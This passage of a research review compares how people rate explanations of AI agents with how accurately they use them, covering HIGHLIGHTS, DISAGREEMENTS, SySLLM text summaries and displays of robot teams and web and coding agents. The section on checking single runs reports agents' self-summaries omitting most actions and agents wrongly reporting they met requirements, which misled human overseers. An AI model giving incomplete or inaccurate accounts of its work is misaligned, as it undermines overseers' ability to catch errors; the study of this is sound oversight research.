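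Participants' comments point to one clip in the Expert's HIGHLIGHTS summary, in which the frog jumps between logs and looks hesitant. One participant wrote that the Expert "seems very indecisive", while Mid-range "seems to have a plan". As with the First summaries in Pacman, the strongest agent looked worse than it was because viewers lacked the context to interpret what they saw.

HIGHLIGHTS makes one summary per agent, so the hesitant clip could mislead people in both comparisons that involved the Expert. The two largest leads are therefore not independent evidence for DISAGREEMENTS. The 24-point lead on the remaining pair may be a better guide to how much DISAGREEMENTS helps when no clip is badly misleading. However, the correct answer for that pair is less certain. The average scores of LimitedVision and Mid-range differ by only about 5,000 points, and each average comes from ten games,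 so luck could explain some of the difference.

The summaries in the invented example looked the same, but the hesitant clip made the Expert's summary stand out for the wrong reason. If viewers had seen the other frog start from the same log, they could have judged whether the jumping was a poor choice or the frog had nowhere better to go.

Comments from the DISAGREEMENTS group suggest that people did make this kind of comparison. One participant wrote that the Expert was "making slightly stronger moves, and pushing ahead further". Each clip let viewers compare how far the two agents got from a shared starting point. This suits Frogger, where a viewer can see which frog is closer to the far bank, but it may help less when progress is harder to see, as with two medical treatments whose effects take months to appear.

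HIGHLIGHTS still helps people compare Frogger agents whose skills differ substantially, as Amitai and Amir had checked in a separate experiment. In the main experiment, they deliberately used agents that could all play reasonably well.

### Recognizing what highway drivers prioritize

The second experiment had 45 participants, who all saw both kinds of summary. The agents were three highway drivers with different rewards, and all three also had a reward for avoiding collisions:

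| Driver | Other rewards |
|---|---|
| ClearLane | High speed, distance from the car in front |
| SocialDistance | Distance from the nearest cars |
| FastRight | High speed, driving in the right-most lane |

Participants compared FastRight with each of the other two drivers. Amitai and Amir left out the third pair because both drivers in it were rewarded for keeping their distance. For each pair, participants answered two questions about which driver showed a trait more strongly. The drivers' reward functions determined the correct answers.

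DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly more correct answers for FastRight and SocialDistance (p = 0.014), mostly because people did badly on one question with HIGHLIGHTS. By coincidence, every clip in SocialDistance's HIGHLIGHTS summary showed the agent in the right-most lane. A viewer could easily have concluded that it preferred that lane, although FastRight was the agent rewarded for being there.

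A different coincidence worked against DISAGREEMENTS in the comparison of ClearLane and FastRight. In some clips, ClearLane's lane had no other cars, so it sped ahead of FastRight and seemed to care less about keeping its distance. People did worse on one question with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Starting both drivers from the same state did not help, because people can't tell from an empty lane how much distance a driver likes to keep.

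Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task, but they have too little data to establish that. A non-significant difference among 45 people doesn't show that two methods are equally good, and with only four questions, one unlucky set of clips can decide the outcome.

The importance formula may also be less suited to agents with different goals. Suppose FastRight ends up in the right-most lane close behind another car, while SocialDistance ends up alone in a lane further left. Each agent assigns a value of 0.9 to its own end state and 0.5 to the other's. Both end states then total 1.4, so the importance is zero and the algorithm ranks this clip last, even though it shows what each driver prefers. Real values will rarely cancel out exactly, but the formula favors disagreements in which both agents value the same end state more highly, and those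 are mostly differences in skill.

Gajcin and colleagues criticize DISAGREEMENTS for this focus on ability. Their own method uses three tests to find disagreements that reflect preferences. Each agent must strongly favor its own action, the two must assign similar values to the starting state, and each must value its own end state about as highly as the other values its own. The invented drivers would pass the last test, since each values its own end state at 0.9.

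In simulations of cars merging into a lane with another car in it, the method compared a cautious driver with four others that had successively larger rewards for making progress. It found 0, 182, 216 and 927 preference-based disagreements, respectively. The driver with no disagreements was the only one of the four that merged behind the other car, as the cautious driver did. The method found no preference-based disagreements in pairs with the same preferences or in pairs with very different skill.

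These results suggest that an algorithm can separate differences in preference from differences in skill, at least in a simple environment. Gajcin and colleagues did not run a user study, so the results don't show whether people would benefit. Their method produces a sentence instead of a video. The sentence lists variables, such as position and speed, for which one agent prefers smaller or larger values.

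### What people thought of the summaries

In the Frogger experiment, neither satisfaction (p = 0.17) nor confidence differed significantly between the groups, even though people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips did no better than guessing on two of the three pairs. They had no way of knowing that the hesitant frog was the best player. With about 37 people in each group, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one.

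The highway participants could compare DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS directly. Amitai and Amir had predicted that people would prefer DISAGREEMENTS, but most said the two were equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS the more helpful method, and more said it contained less irrelevant information. But more people found HIGHLIGHTS the more pleasing method, perhaps because it was easier to watch one car than to follow two in colored boxes. A single question about overall preference would not have shown that people rated helpfulness and pleasantness differently.

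The large gain in accuracy came from the Frogger experiment, while the direct comparison of the two methods came from the highway experiment, which had different participants, environments and tasks. Together, they don't show that people failed to appreciate a method that had greatly improved their choices. In the highway experiment, DISAGREEMENTS clearly helped with only one pair of drivers, so participants who called the methods equally beneficial may have been right. The Frogger participants, whose choices did improve greatly, never saw the other method. The evidence that accuracy can rise without people noticing comes mainly from their satisfaction and confidence ratings. Text summaries later produced the opposite pattern: people strongly preferred them but did not identify agents better with them.

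A later paper by Amitai and colleagues cites this study as showing that the two-agent display is "efficient and satisfying for users". The ratings show only that people were not significantly less satisfied with the display than with HIGHLIGHTS.

### The display or the choice of states

The two Frogger groups saw different moments, but their videos also differed in other ways. Each of the two DISAGREEMENTS videos showed both agents on one screen, starting from the same state, so people saw each agent in ten clips per comparison. The HIGHLIGHTS group saw each agent in five. The DISAGREEMENTS videos also ran more slowly. Any of these differences could have helped the DISAGREEMENTS group choose, even if the states it saw were no more informative.

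The experiment lacked two groups that would have helped to separate these explanations. One would have watched the disagreement clips in a separate video for each agent. The other would have watched both agents side by side, starting from the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects.

The later study by Amitai and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. It used the same kind of display to show what a single driver would have done after its second-best action. All participants saw the same situations for a given driver, so the main difference between the groups was whether they saw only ordinary clips or also the alternative path. People who saw the alternative path were more accurate, which suggests that the display helps, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the groups had only 27 and 30 people.

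The choice of states also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with states sampled by frequency, the alternative path and the reward bars were both useful in informative states. In less informative states, people did worse than chance with either one alone and better than chance only with both.

Amitai and colleagues also tried selecting states by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This worked badly because the driver usually returned to its original path right after the forced action, so the two paths on the screen were almost identical. A side-by-side version of HIGHLIGHTS could have a similar problem, since two competent agents often act alike in the states it selects. Showing the disagreement clips as separate videos would be a fairer test, because viewers would see the same behavior as the DISAGREEMENTS group, just not on a shared screen.

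## Text against video: a strong preference without better identification

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's descriptions of an agent's behavior with video clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Three quarters of participants preferred the text, but it did not significantly improve their ability to recognize the agent. In Frogger, by contrast, showing two agents on one screen helped people choose the better player without making them more satisfied.

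### How SySLLM writes a summary

The method, SySLLM, first turns an agent's behavior into words. In the user study, the agents act in MiniGrid Unlock, a small gridworld in which an agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and open a door. At every step, hand-written rules produce one caption for what the agent sees, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and another for what it does, such as "move forward". Admoni and colleagues recorded 50 episodes of each agent this way, along with the reward it had earned so far.

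A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then receives the captions, a description of the game, and instructions to cover recurring patterns, the agent's decision-making, its efficiency and the influence of its field of vision. Some records, such as those from Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, are too long for the model to read at once. The program splits these records, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries.

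A language model gives a somewhat different answer each time, so SySLLM requests several summaries and keeps one. A second model converts each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program averages the K lists and measures how far each summary is from the average:

c = (1/K) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ)

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

The program keeps the summary whose distance from the average ranks in the middle. If six summaries had distances of 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.45, it would keep the third. Admoni and colleagues reason that summaries near the average capture broad regularities while those further away contain more specific detail, so a middle one balances the two. Participants are therefore less likely to read a highly unusual summary. But the program never compares the summaries with the record of what the agent did, so a false claim that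 appears in most of the six would probably also appear in the one it keeps.

### Checking the text against experts

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries, three per agent. They watched a 120-second video of the agent and wrote their own summary, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into individual claims. Recall is the share of the students' claims that also appeared in the SySLLM summary, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the students accepted. Partial matches counted as half. Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision averaged 0.839.

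Admoni and colleagues describe both scores as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the averages but not of every agent. Recall for the goal-directed Unlock agent was only 0.687, ranging from 0.50 to 0.92 across experts. They report no expert scores for the random Unlock agent. Both Unlock agents were used in the user study. The two Crafter agents also raise the averages. For the six MiniGrid agents alone, recall was 0.814 and precision 0.819.

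Precision may also be somewhat overstated. When SySLLM made a claim that an expert had not made, the expert read it and decided whether to agree, and agreeing with a plausible claim is easier than coming up with it.

The experts did reject some claims. For a maze environment called Crossing, all three marked this sentence from SySLLM's summary as wrong: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." A MiniGrid agent has no action for checking, because it automatically receives a view of the nearby squares at every step.

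The full summary of the goal-directed agent contains another apparent error. It refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers collected 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the model may have used that number by mistake.

The summaries of the goal-directed and short-sighted agents both include the claim, in nearly the same words, that the agent's immediate field of vision heavily influences its decisions, even though the goal-directed agent sees 7 by 7 squares and the short-sighted agent only 3 by 3. The prompt had asked about vision, so the model was likely to comment on it for any agent. The claim may be acceptable for each agent, but it does not help a reader tell them apart. Expert precision scores do not measure this problem, because the experts judged whether a claim was correct, not whether it was distinctive.

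### Ratings from people who had already watched the agent

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept 192 after exclusions. The study used three agents:

| Agent | Opens the door | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 93% of the time | 20 steps |
| Short-sighted | 77% | 44 steps |
| Random | Never | 70 steps |

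In the first task, each person watched either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent for 120 seconds. They then rated a text summary and a video summary of that agent on eight statements, with the order varying between participants.

The text got higher ratings than the video on all eight statements, which covered qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The overall difference was very large (t = 13.99), with the average gap between a participant's two ratings about equal to the standard deviation of those gaps. Asked to choose which summary better reflected the agent's behavior, 145 of the 192 participants (75.5%) chose the text.

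Participants also rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the average was 5.97. This average is harder to interpret than the 75.5% who chose text, because it is unclear what a 7 meant. If it always meant a strong preference for text, the 47 people who chose the video must have been close to neutral. Even if all 47 had answered 4, the other 145 would have needed to average 6.6. If each person instead rated how strongly they preferred the summary they had chosen, the 5.97 includes strong preferences for video.

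Watching the agent for two minutes beforehand probably gave the text summaries an advantage. Participants had just seen full episodes, so a video summary mostly showed them more of the same, while the text interpreted what they had seen. But people normally use a policy summary because they have not watched the agent, so the clips would be new to them and the text would be hard to check.

The quality of the clips is also uncertain. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ranks moments by Q-values, but PPO, the method used to train these agents, does not normally produce them. It learns how likely the agent should be to take each action and how good each state is. The random agent learned nothing. Admoni and colleagues describe the ranking only in terms of Q-values, so it is unclear how they ranked moments for these agents. If their substitute worked poorly, the text was compared with weak clips.

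### Matching summaries to agents

In the second task, participants used only the kind of summary they had seen first in the rating task. They answered three questions, one for each agent, by matching a summary to one of three short videos. Anyone who got all three right earned an extra £1.

Admoni and colleagues plot the success rates in a chart without printing the numbers, but the odds ratios and test statistics make it possible to work them out. The counts below, with 93 people in one group and 99 in the other, reproduce all three odds ratios and all three test statistics to the last digit:

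| Agent in the summary | Correct with text | Correct with video | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 78 of 93 (84%) | 89 of 99 (90%) | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 49 of 93 (53%) | 59 of 99 (60%) | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 70 of 93 (75%) | 68 of 99 (69%) | 1.39 | 0.39 |

The columns are labeled on the assumption that each odds ratio is the odds with text divided by the odds with video. The researchers do not specify this, but they list text first in their confidence results. On that assumption, video was ahead for the goal-directed and random agents, and text was ahead for the short-sighted one. If the ratios run the other way, the two column labels should be swapped. None of the differences is significant either way.

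Over all three questions, 71% of answers were correct with text and 73% with video. Both groups did much better than the one-third expected from guessing. The random agent was the hardest to recognize, perhaps because it has no consistent behavior for a summary to convey.

The design made it harder to find a difference between text and video. In the first task, everyone had seen both a text and a video summary of one agent, which was the goal-directed agent for roughly half the participants and the short-sighted agent for the rest. When that agent appeared again in the matching task, participants in both groups could draw on both summaries and on two minutes of full episodes. Only the random agent was new to everyone.

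The task may also have favored video. People in the video group compared clips with other clips, so they could look for the same style of movement. People in the text group had to work out what a written description would look like on the screen. If they did about as well despite this extra step, the text may have conveyed more about the agent than their scores reflect. Asking both groups to predict the agent's next action would be a fairer comparison.

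### How large a difference the study could have missed

A non-significant result is informative only if the study would probably have detected a difference that matters. With n people in each group and an average success rate of p, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with the 80% chance of detection. For 96 people per group and a success rate of 60%, the formula gives 0.20, or 20 percentage points. For example, if half the participants succeeded with video, about 70% would have to succeed with text before the study could be expected to find the difference. The detectable gap is smaller when most people answer correctly:

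| Agent in the summary | Text minus video | 95% confidence interval | Gap the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | −6 points | −16 to +4 | 14 points |
| Random | −7 points | −21 to +7 | 20 points |
| Short-sighted | +7 points | −6 to +19 | 18 points |

The data do not establish Admoni and colleagues' claim that people who used text performed "equally well or better" in this task. Text had a higher success rate on only one question, and that lead could easily be due to chance. To show that two methods work equally well, researchers have to rule out any difference large enough to matter. The results for the goal-directed and random agents do not rule out a 10-point loss of accuracy, if a loss of that size would matter. A study would need about 380 people per group to detect it reliably, four times as many as this one had.

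Combining the three questions gives a narrower interval, with text 2 points behind video and a range from about 9 points worse to 5 points better. The true interval may be somewhat wider, because each person answered three questions and their answers are not fully independent. Still, a large overall benefit of text is unlikely, at least for this task and these agents. The ratings were a more sensitive measure, but that alone does not explain the mismatch, because an improvement in recognition anywhere near as clear as the improvement in ratings would probably have shown up in the study.

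Confidence differed only on the question about the short-sighted agent. People who had read the text were more confident in their answers than people who had watched the video (p = 0.0008), but their 7-point lead in accuracy was not significant. They were not necessarily overconfident, because a real gain of 7 points would justify some extra confidence. The text may also have made people feel more certain because it described a concrete habit, following the wall on the right and moving forward until meeting an obstacle. A reader who spots this habit in a video can feel sure of the answer, even if another agent sometimes moves the same way.

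### Why people liked the text

Many participants said they learned things from the text that they could not learn from the clips. One had noticed the agent turning unexpectedly and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another thought the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". A third considered the text objective, because understanding the video depended on the viewer's interpretation.

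However, GPT-4 Turbo worked from captions of what the agent saw and did, along with the rewards, without access to the agent's code or neural network. Its account of the agent's reasons was therefore also an interpretation, based on the same kind of evidence a person gets from watching. It had 50 full episodes, so it could detect patterns that are hard to spot in a few clips, but those patterns don't necessarily show why the agent acted as it did. For example, the short-sighted agent may seem to follow a rule about walls when it is just reacting to the few squares it can see.

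The preference for the text is still understandable, because it describes what the agent is doing, while viewers of the clips have to work that out themselves. The text can also include facts that no short clip shows, such as that the goal-directed agent usually needs 15 to 25 steps. Someone who has to write a report about an agent might reasonably prefer such a text even if it doesn't help them recognize the agent in a video.

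A wrong interpretation would read just as smoothly. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, an outline of her doctoral research, warns that fluent explanations can create a "false sense of understanding" and that more abstract summaries are harder to check against what the agent does. A claim such as "the agent turns right at the first wall" is easy to test against a recording. The summary of the goal-directed agent also included the claim that it has "a robust underlying policy", and it is much less clear what would count as evidence against that.

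### Language that people like but that misleads them

Two other studies of language explanations suggest that this concern is realistic, although both tested explanations of single decisions instead of whole policies. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people compared plain-language explanations with decision trees, which lay out a choice as a series of yes-or-no questions, and with maps of which features mattered most. People preferred the language explanations and made decisions faster with them than with the decision trees, but they also made more mistakes in a row (p = 0.001). The researchers still call language the "gold standard" for their task because it did better on most of their measures.

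*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving a language model information about an agent. The agents search a building for victims. One clears rubble and the other treats the injured. In the simpler method, the language model reads a sample of the agent's states and actions, much as it does in SySLLM. In the other, the researchers first train a decision tree to imitate the agent, and the language model reads only the questions and answers in the tree that led to the action it has to explain.

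Twenty-nine people watched part of a run and predicted the agent's next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with explanations based on the raw record (p < 0.001), and four times as high as with no explanation. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with explanations based on the raw record than with none, although Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

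Yet people did not significantly prefer the explanations that had helped them. In 81 direct comparisons, their ratings of how well the two kinds helped them understand the agent's next action were almost evenly balanced. People clearly preferred explanations written by a human expert to the ones based on the tree, but did not predict significantly better with them.

A separate test without participants suggests how the raw record misled people. Zhang and colleagues picked moments when an agent's move was consistent with either exploring every room first or stopping along the way to clear rubble and rescue victims. When the agent was in fact exploring first, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of 20 cases using the tree and in none using the raw record. With the raw record, GPT-4 treated the agent as one that would rescue people as soon as it could, which is what most readers would expect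 of a rescue robot. Such an explanation sounds sensible but leads the reader to predict the wrong next move.

The same mistake is possible with SySLLM, since its language model is also given the goal of the game and a record of states and actions. SySLLM has more evidence, because it summarizes 50 episodes, and its summary did describe the random agent as having no coherent strategy. But that agent never opened the door. An agent that usually reaches the expected goal while pursuing something else would be a harder test, and none of the three Unlock agents was like that.

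Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. The marks did not significantly match the claims that the language model had invented, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect such claims. But the estimate is very imprecise, so the odds of marking an explanation could have been anywhere from a quarter as high to ten times as high when it contained an invented claim. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation based on the raw record did not fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it as much as the alternative or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

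## Summaries of robot teams and of language-model agents' runs

Most of the summaries so far, including the language-model summaries that Admoni and colleagues tested, cover one agent's policy in a game or a driving simulation. Researchers have also summarized the joint policy of a robot team, which determines what several robots do together. Others summarize a single run of a language-model agent that, for example, writes code or searches the web. A summary of one run covers what the agent did that time, not what it would do another time, so it isn't a policy summary. The tests also differ, because people have to work out what happened in the run or whether its result is correct.

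Here too, people's ratings often don't match their accuracy. People answered more questions about robot teams correctly with better summaries, but rated those summaries about the same as the others on most qualities. A new display for a web-browsing agent made people more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

### A chart of what each robot does

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarizes the policies of robots that rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles. In their example, a rescue takes a drone and a ground robot, while removing an obstacle takes two ground robots. The researchers describe each situation by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim, and count how often the trained team moves from one situation to another. Even with three robots, this gives 63 situations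 and 577 transitions, too many for a person to read.

The algorithm therefore looks for the team's most probable run from start to finish. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the algorithm gives each step a cost and finds the run with the lowest total:

cost of a step = −log(probability of the step)

A run with two steps of probability 0.7 ranks above a run with steps of 0.9 and 0.5, because its total probability is higher (0.49 versus 0.45). The summary is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at which the team completes a task. In one example, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, then two ground robots remove the obstacle, then the drone fights the fire.

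The most probable run can still be rare. The example run passes through eight situations. If each of the seven steps between them had a probability of 80%, the team would follow that exact run only 21% of the time. The chart shows no probabilities, so a viewer could easily assume that the team always follows this run.

In the user study, 116 people answered two questions with charts and two with animations. Both formats showed the most probable run, so the comparison isolates the effect of format better than most earlier studies do. People got 1.8 out of 2 questions right with charts and 0.9 with animations (p ≤ 0.01). The reported test has 462 degrees of freedom, which suggests that Boggess and colleagues treated all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four. Treating them this way overstates the precision, but the gap is large enough to be significant either way.

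One question was which robots the team needed to remove an obstacle. The chart lists those robots in a single column, while people watching the animation had to notice which robots were at the obstacle when it disappeared. As with reward bars, part of the chart's advantage may come from a question that matches its layout.

Participants also rated each format on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust. Only completeness differed significantly, in favor of charts (p ≤ 0.02). Charts had no higher an average rating for understanding than animations, even though people had answered twice as many questions correctly with charts. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the movement and seeing the robots complete their tasks.

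The questionnaire's wording explains only part of this. For completeness, people rated whether they had all the information they needed to answer the questions, so it makes sense that this rating followed accuracy. But the actionability rating, which covered whether the explanations helped people know how to answer, did not differ significantly.

### Ratings from people who knew their scores

The 2022 method assumes that one policy controls the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The robots share no clock, so the order of their tasks is partly unknown. Suppose robot 1 checks the stairs and robot 2 fights a fire, and each then helps with the same rescue. The rescue must come last, but the stairs and the fire could have come in either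 order.

The algorithm draws an arrow from each task in a robot's list to the next. If two robots work on the same task, their lists share a node in the diagram. Tasks with no path of arrows between them have no known order. In the study, people saw this information as a table of which robots do which tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. They saw the three most common plans from 100 runs, with the frequency of each.

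The baseline showed a separate flowchart for each robot, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. This can mislead people about the team. In an invented example, two robots can each go to the fire or the victim first:

| Robot 1 goes first to | Robot 2 goes first to | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Victim | 40% |
| Victim | Fire | 40% |
| Fire | Fire | 20% |

Each robot goes to the fire first in 60% of runs, so the baseline would highlight the fire for both, even though both go there first in only 20% of runs.

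Twenty people each answered six questions with each summary, about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summary and 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01). Again, completeness was the only one of the seven ratings that differed significantly (p ≤ 0.04). One significant difference among seven ratings could be due to chance, but that is less likely when the same rating differs in two studies with different participants.

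People may give different summaries similar ratings simply because they do not know whether their own answers were right. In the Frogger experiment, for instance, the people who misjudged the hesitant frog could not tell that its summary had misled them. In the robot study, Boggess and colleagues told participants how accurate they had been before asking for the ratings. Six of the seven ratings still did not differ significantly, so not knowing their scores cannot explain the lack of difference.

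The feedback also changes what the ratings measure, because someone who has just learned that half their answers were wrong may rate the summary lower for that reason. This could explain some of the difference in completeness ratings. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same rating also differed in the 2022 paper, which mentions no such feedback.

It is unclear how much the feedback mattered, because every participant received it. Participants also rated the first summary before seeing the second, so three out of six may have seemed a reasonable score on a hard quiz. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Boggess and colleagues offer another explanation, that flowcharts are familiar and people may like them even when they are less clear about teamwork.

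### Working with the robot

Researchers can also test a summary of a team's strategy by making the viewer part of the team. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had people play two games with simulated robots. In one game, set in a maze, the person and a robot each had to fetch a jewel from behind a door that opened only while the other player stood on a button. Before playing, some people saw the key states that every run of a given strategy passes through, shown with short captions as either images or pauses in a video. Others saw an ordinary video or got no explanation.

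People who saw the key states finished their first maze game faster than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.01), while ordinary videos did not help significantly. People's ratings of how fluently the team had worked together did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.122). The type of explanation accounted for 14% of the variation in these ratings, which is a large effect by convention, but with only 8 to 14 people per group, the study was probably too small to show whether the effect was real.

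In the second game, players had to reach their goals without colliding. All three kinds of explanation made the first game faster and raised the fluency ratings. People were rating the teamwork, so the ratings show only indirectly what they thought of the explanations.

### Checking a single run

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record.

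A good summary leaves out a lot, since a developer does not need to know every file the agent opened. But how much a summary covered did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, so a reader cannot treat a sparse summary as a warning sign. The study had no human readers, so it does not show how well people judge a run from these summaries.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people, using an agent that searches the web to answer questions. The agent's standard display lists every step, with screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps. In a first study, 12 people found this display long-winded and missed small errors that changed the result. For example, the agent sometimes could not find the price of a child's aquarium ticket and estimated it, and only half of the people affected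 noticed.

The researchers then made three shorter summaries by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a text with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct and ranked the displays:

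| Summary | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 2.75 |
| Text with links | 63% | 52% | 2.17 |
| Checklist | 77% | 65% | 2.08 |

The summaries rank in the same order by accuracy and by preference, but this is weak evidence that the two measures agree. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The gap in preference between the checklist and the text is a single rank from one person. People also distinguished between what they liked and what they thought would help. They ranked the original display last for overall preference, but the eight people asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first on average.

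People using the flowchart may have had low accuracy on wrong answers because it shows the agent's approach clearly but can hide a mistake in carrying out one of the steps. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the approach seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the original display and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The reported averages make it possible to work out the counts behind these figures:

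| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer, 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

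The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so low confidence was some sign of an error. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. However, people accepted only 11 wrong answers under each display, and the interval for the rise in confidence after accepting a wrong answer barely excludes zero.

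One possible cause is the green check marks on the checklist. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants could also search the web, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest may have evened out accuracy between the displays.

The final study did not include a preference rating. In interviews, many people said the new display made the run easier to navigate, and they particularly liked the list of requirements. Others said it still had too much text and took time to learn.

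Two other displays of agents' runs did improve accuracy. People using one of them, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues' *AgentGUI* (2026), answered questions about recorded runs more accurately than with an existing dashboard (93% against 80%) and faster (90 seconds per question against 145). They also reported less mental effort and frustration. The study had only eight participants, so these figures are rough estimates.

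In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a diagram of a coding agent's steps with 20 people. Participants answered 95% of questions about the runs correctly with the diagram and 76% with the usual text log, and they took less than half as long with the diagram. The researchers did not ask them to rate the two displays. Eight other people later gave the full system a high usability score, but they had no second display to compare it with.

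### Where the two measures agreed

In their 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues also tested written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" An existing method's answers mentioned irrelevant fires and obstacles but left out the ground robot that the drone needed. The new method's answers included only the relevant conditions. The same 116 people got an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions right with the new answers and 2.3 with the old ones, and they rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities. Boggess and colleagues found the same pattern for decentralized teams, with 21 people.

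The questionnaire can therefore detect a difference when people notice one. People can easily see irrelevant details in a written answer, but little in an animation shows viewers that they have missed which robots worked together.

Accuracy and confidence also rose together in Joshi's *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), in which 20 people diagnosed failed runs of a coding agent. Among the ten with technical backgrounds, accuracy in identifying the cause was 42% with the raw record, 68% with an added explanation from a general-purpose language model, and 89% with a structured report. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. The other ten were less accurate but showed the same pattern. However, the structured report names the root cause, so people could repeat it. Each person also saw only one failure in each format.

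Ratings and performance agree for the written answers about robot teams, Joshi's reports and the collision-avoidance game, and for AgentGUI if lower reported effort counts as a favorable rating. They mostly disagree for both robot-team summaries, where only ratings of completeness followed accuracy, and for the web agent's new display, where confidence rose but people caught no more errors. The maze game also suggests disagreement, though less clearly. Yan and colleagues measured only performance when they compared the two displays, so their study doesn't show whether ratings would agree with it.

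## Why preference and accuracy come apart: the studies compared

The table covers the policy-summary studies that tested people and also asked what they thought of the summaries. It leaves out studies that measured only confidence, or that had people rate something else, such as teamwork with a robot. A study that made two comparisons has two rows.

| Study | Comparison | Test | Effect on accuracy | Rating | Effect on rating | Do they agree? |
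|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Choose the better Pacman player | Higher | Preference | Favored HIGHLIGHTS, significantly only for the strongest agent | Partly |
| Amir and Amir | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | Choose the better Pacman player | Higher on the hardest pair | Preference | No significant difference | No |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against frequency-based clips | Pick key objects; choose the better player | Higher on both | Satisfaction | Higher after one task only | Partly |
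| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Heat maps against none | Pick key objects; choose the better player | No significant gain | Satisfaction | No significant gain | Yes |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Altered images against none | Pick each agent's key object | Higher | Satisfaction | Lower | No |
| Septon and colleagues | Reward bars against clips | Rank an agent's priorities | Higher | Satisfaction | About the same as for HIGHLIGHTS clips | No |
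| Amitai and colleagues | Videos of alternative paths, with and without reward bars | Rank an agent's priorities | Higher with bars | Satisfaction; ranking | Satisfaction flat; over half ranked the combination last | No |
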